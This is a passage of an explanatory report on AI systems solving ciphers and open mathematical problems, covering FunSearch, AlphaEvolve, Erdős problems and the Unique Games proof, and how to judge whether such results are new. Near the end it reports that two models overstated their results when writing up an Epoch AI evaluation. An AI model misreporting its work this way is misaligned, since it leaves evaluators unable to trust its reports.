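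Church told Live Science that the solution is "mechanically testable", because a wrong key would have essentially no chance of producing coherent text that fits the history. The mathematician Claude Shannon made this argument precise in 1949. Suppose a cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. There are 26! possible keys, or about 2^88, so a codebreaker needs about 88 bits to pick out the right one. Because English is repetitive, each letter of a message supplies about 3.2 bits. If the message is much longer than 28 letters (88 ÷ 3.2), only the right key is likely to give readable English. A code that also has symbols for syllables and whole words needs a longer message, and a symbol that appears only once may remain uncertain.

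The same fact gives programmers a standard way to break simple ciphers:

```
key = random_key()
for attempt in range(1_000_000):
    new_key = swap_two_letters(key)
    if score(decode(text, new_key)) > score(decode(text, key)):
        key = new_key
```

The function `score` measures how much a text resembles the right language, for example by counting common groups of letters. The program makes a small change to the key and keeps the change if the decrypted text scores higher. In 1812, the British officer George Scovell broke a French army code of about 1,400 numbers by hand, largely by using the words that French clerks had left uncoded to guess the rest from context.

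A readable letter shows the key is right, but GPT-6 Astra could have found the key with a program like this one, by reasoning as Scovell did, or in some new way. Running standard codebreaking software on the model's transcription would help tell these apart. If the software broke the code by itself, the hard part would have been reading a bad scan. Church's single prompt suggests that the model chose its own strategy, which the agents working on RSA-260 didn't have to do.

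The letter was one of many ciphers that people solved with AI that autumn. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that most of those on it had been solved since mid-September. In The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP report, codebreakers call AI a "turning point", though some regret that puzzles they had enjoyed for years are now so easy. It seems likely that many of the ciphers had gone unsolved because few people had the time or the mix of skills to work on them. So many solutions within a few weeks would be surprising if each cipher had needed its own new idea. One version of the headline of TechRadar's *AI keeps breaking old encryption mysteries* quotes a similar opinion: "What AI mostly brings is persistence."

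### Searching for a program that finds the answer

In the factoring records, the computer ran a search that people had designed decades earlier. A model can also help design the search. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind used this approach in a system called FunSearch to find a new result on the cap set problem. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the work in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*.

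A point in this problem is a list of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different points form a line if, in every position, their numbers are all the same or all different. For example, 00, 11 and 22 form a line, as do 00, 01 and 02. A cap set is a collection of points that contains no line, and the problem is to make it as large as possible.

One easy way to build a cap set is to use only the points made of 0s and 1s. Three such points can't all differ in any position, so they could form a line only if they matched in every position, which would make them the same point. This gives 2^n points in dimension n, or 256 of the 6,561 points in dimension 8. Mathematicians had found a cap set of 496 points in that dimension, and FunSearch found one of 512.

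The researchers wrote most of the program by hand. In simplified form, it looks like this:

```
def build_cap_set(n):
    cap_set = []
    for point in sorted(all_points(n), key=priority, reverse=True):
        if makes_no_line(point, cap_set):
            cap_set.append(point)
    return cap_set
```

It goes through all the points in order of priority and keeps each one that doesn't complete a line. The model's task was to write the function `priority`. A simple version is

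```
def priority(point):
    return -point.count(2)
```

which puts the points without a 2 first. The program then builds the easy cap set of 256 points and can't add any more, because every other point forms a line with two of those already chosen. (To find the two, replace all its 2s with 0s, then with 1s.) A better function gives a larger set.

FunSearch improved the function in a loop:

1. The software picks two earlier versions from a database, favoring those with high scores, and puts them in a prompt that asks for a better one.
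2. The language model writes a new version.
3. The computer runs it and counts the points in the resulting cap set. It discards versions that crash or take too long.
4. The new version and its score go into the database, and the process starts again.

The database consists of separate groups, called islands, so that one early success doesn't take over. From time to time, the software empties the weakest islands and restarts them with good programs from the others.

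A run involved on the order of a million programs, and only 4 of 140 runs found the 512-point set. As with the thousands of programs that GPT-4o wrote for each grid puzzle, the scorer did much of the sorting of good ideas from bad. But the researchers could not have tried every possible set, since there are 2^6,561 of them. They reduced the problem to writing one short function, and the model's proposals were good enough that selecting among them led to better ones.

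People could also learn from the programs. While studying the function FunSearch had written for a related problem, the researchers noticed a symmetry they hadn't expected. They then searched only for symmetric solutions. This made the search much smaller and led to a better bound on how fast the largest cap sets grow with n. By this report's definition, noticing the symmetry was an insight. The symmetry was already in the program, but as far as anyone can tell, only the researchers recognized that it was useful.

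### Forty-eight multiplications

A later DeepMind system, AlphaEvolve (2025), can rewrite whole programs instead of one function. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square tables of numbers) with fewer multiplications.

The usual method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes 8 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes 7. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method twice, first to the blocks and then inside them, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices of complex numbers.

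AlphaEvolve started with a standard optimization program, which adjusts a candidate method little by little until it gives correct products, and made a series of changes to it. A computer then ran the improved program, which found the 48 multiplications. So the model redesigned the search but didn't write out the multiplications itself. Checking the result only takes some algebra.

AlphaEvolve's method, with 48 multiplications, was the first improvement on Strassen's 49 for complex matrices among methods that work on blocks. Abraham Waksman had published a method with 46 multiplications in 1970, but it assumes that a × b equals b × a. That is true of numbers but not of matrices, so Waksman's method doesn't work on blocks.

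### What the search adds to the model

DeepMind's researchers tested what each part of AlphaEvolve contributed by removing one at a time. In one version, the model always received the original program instead of the best ones so far. In another, a smaller model wrote all the changes. Both versions did worse on matrix multiplication and on the problem of how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size, so reusing the best programs and the quality of the proposed changes both mattered.

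*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) tests how much the elaborate selection in systems like AlphaEvolve adds by comparing them with much simpler methods, such as sampling many programs independently from the same prompt. On problems about mathematical bounds, the simple methods did as well or better. Results depended most on how people had framed the problem and how much expert knowledge they had put in the prompt.

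The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because feedback could help AlphaEvolve on two problems without helping on others. But the second study is a reason to give less of the credit to the selection and more to the people who set up the problem. For cap sets, the choice to build the set greedily and have the model write only `priority` probably helped as much as a great many more tries would have.

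By mid-2026, leading models needed far less of this machinery. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes OpenAI's August 1 announcement of ten results on long-standing open problems in mathematics and computer science. An internal version of Astra produced them, and the tokens for all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's prices for Sol, or $200 per problem. That figure may leave out attempts on problems the model failed to solve. Still, at that price, the model more likely reasoned at length about each problem than selected from millions of programs.

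### Solutions that were already in print

An answer may look new only because nobody has checked the literature. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He said that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, and Weil deleted the post.

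GPT-5 found the papers by searching, not from memory. This was useful because an old paper may solve a problem without mentioning Erdős or using the same terms. But finding a solution is a different achievement from inventing one, and people confused the two because they treated a label on a website as evidence that a solution was new.

AI systems later did solve some open Erdős problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the announcement of a benchmark of unsolved problems, says that even these results were hard to put in context, because some of the problems might be unimportant and few people may have tried to solve them. A problem that someone mentioned once in 1970 may have needed only an afternoon's work from a competent mathematician. Its solution would be new, but a known technique could easily be enough to find it.

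For that reason, the benchmark sorts its problems by significance. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) says the ratings rely on the opinions of mathematicians, especially those on its editorial board. It also says that by July 2026, AI systems had made highly significant contributions to mathematics without human help, and gives the unit distance problem as an example. That problem, also from Erdős, is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Generations of mathematicians had worked on it.

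### A completely new construction

The clearest case of a new method is probably the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A unique game is a puzzle with many variables, each of which takes one of k values. Each condition links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. For example, if the values run from 0 to 4, a condition could be that y is two more than x, wrapping around to 0 after 4.

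If some assignment satisfies every condition, a program can find it easily by trying each value for one variable and using the conditions to work out the rest. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes hard when even a few conditions must fail. His conjecture states that for any small ε above zero, there is a k for which it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where some assignment satisfies at least a share 1 − ε of the conditions from puzzles where no assignment satisfies more than a share ε. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

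The conjecture has consequences for many problems, such as dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum number of links. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard.

In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture on October 6, 2026, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

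A construction here is a procedure that turns any instance of a problem already known to be hard into a unique game with the required gap. A computer can check a cap set or a factor directly, but it can't confirm a construction by trying cases because there are infinitely many, so someone has to prove that it works.

Moshkovitz's opinion carries weight because she knows which constructions people had tried and where they failed. It also fits the problem's history, since specialists spent 24 years on the conjecture and one of them would probably have found the proof if a known technique had been enough. The proof is strong evidence of a technique that is new to the world, though the technique's ingredients may well be familiar, as in Boden's combinational creativity.

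Experts must understand a proof to judge its novelty, and some recent proofs are hard to understand. In late October 2026, Anthropic was among those to post a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Anthropic's Lean proof has about 152,000 lines. Less than a day later, in *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$*, Rousseau (2026) used the counting method behind the refutations to prove that a program that makes no random choices can find the smallest prime factor of N in a number of steps that grows more slowly than any fixed power of N, such as N^0.01. The best previously proven bound was roughly N^(1/5) steps.

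Unlike the RSA records, this theorem gives a new guarantee about factoring but no new factors. It doesn't make RSA easier to break, because mathematicians already expect the number field sieve to be about as fast as the theorem guarantees, or faster, though nobody has proved that it always is.

To trust Rousseau's result, a reader has to check only the 13 lines of Lean that state the theorem, because the computer has checked the other 35,000 or so. But when Rousseau posted it, nobody had written a human-readable explanation of the counting method. Lean can't determine whether the proof's main idea had already appeared in an earlier paper. To check that, someone first has to find the idea in the code, and Rousseau hopes that the shorter proof will help.

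### Proofs and counterexamples

Sceptics can point out that many AI results in mathematics are counterexamples, which a search can sometimes find without much understanding. In 1966, for instance, a computer search disproved a conjecture that Leonhard Euler had made two centuries earlier by finding that

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

Several AI results in the summer of 2026 were of this type. The Algorithmic Bridge lists two from the last days of July, refutations of the 30-year-old Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture and the 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture.

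In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong user djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results that people produced over the past decade. djbinder therefore found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples.

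The ranking also helps in judging how significant the 32 results are. Mathematicians have usually tried hard to solve the problems they mention most, so the results are unlikely to have come from easy problems that had been neglected.

The count is weaker evidence about whether the methods were new. A proof may require only a standard technique applied patiently, and finding a counterexample may require a clever idea about where to look. Nobody could find a counterexample to a statement about infinitely large objects by listing candidates one at a time. Specialists would have to read each result, as Moshkovitz did with the Unique Games proof, to learn how many needed a new technique.

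### Hiding a discovery from the model

Evaluators can't choose when a model will solve a famous problem, and if it fails, they may not know whether the problem was solvable. They can avoid both difficulties by testing the model on a problem that people first solved after its training data ended. The evaluators then know that a solution exists and how good it is, and the model can't have read about it.

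In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a method for training AI systems and compared the results with a recent human method that two of the models had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

These percentages are shares of the human method's gain over ordinary training. If ordinary training scored 40 and the human method scored 60, 15% of the gain would mean a score of 43, and 2% would mean 40.4. Improvements that small could come from adjusting settings, which is a known technique. Giving an automatic tuning program the same budget would show whether the models had contributed anything more.

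The result is good evidence that neither model reinvented the human method or found an equally good one. It is weaker evidence that the models can't invent methods at all, because it concerns a single discovery. The researchers who made that discovery may have been lucky or built on years of unpublished failed attempts. A fairer comparison would give the same task and budget to people who also hadn't seen the method, though such people would be hard to find once the method was well known.

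Both models also overstated their results when they wrote them up. If Epoch AI had relied on those descriptions, it might have credited the models with a discovery they hadn't made, but the researchers could compare each method's measured gain with the human method's.

Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method, so their results provide little evidence of invention. Knowing the method was not enough for them to fully solve the task, just as advice to write a generator was not enough for the weaker agents in the Brainfuck experiment. This kind of test also soon stops being useful, because newer models already know of the discovery it relies on, so evaluators will need another recent discovery for each new generation of models.
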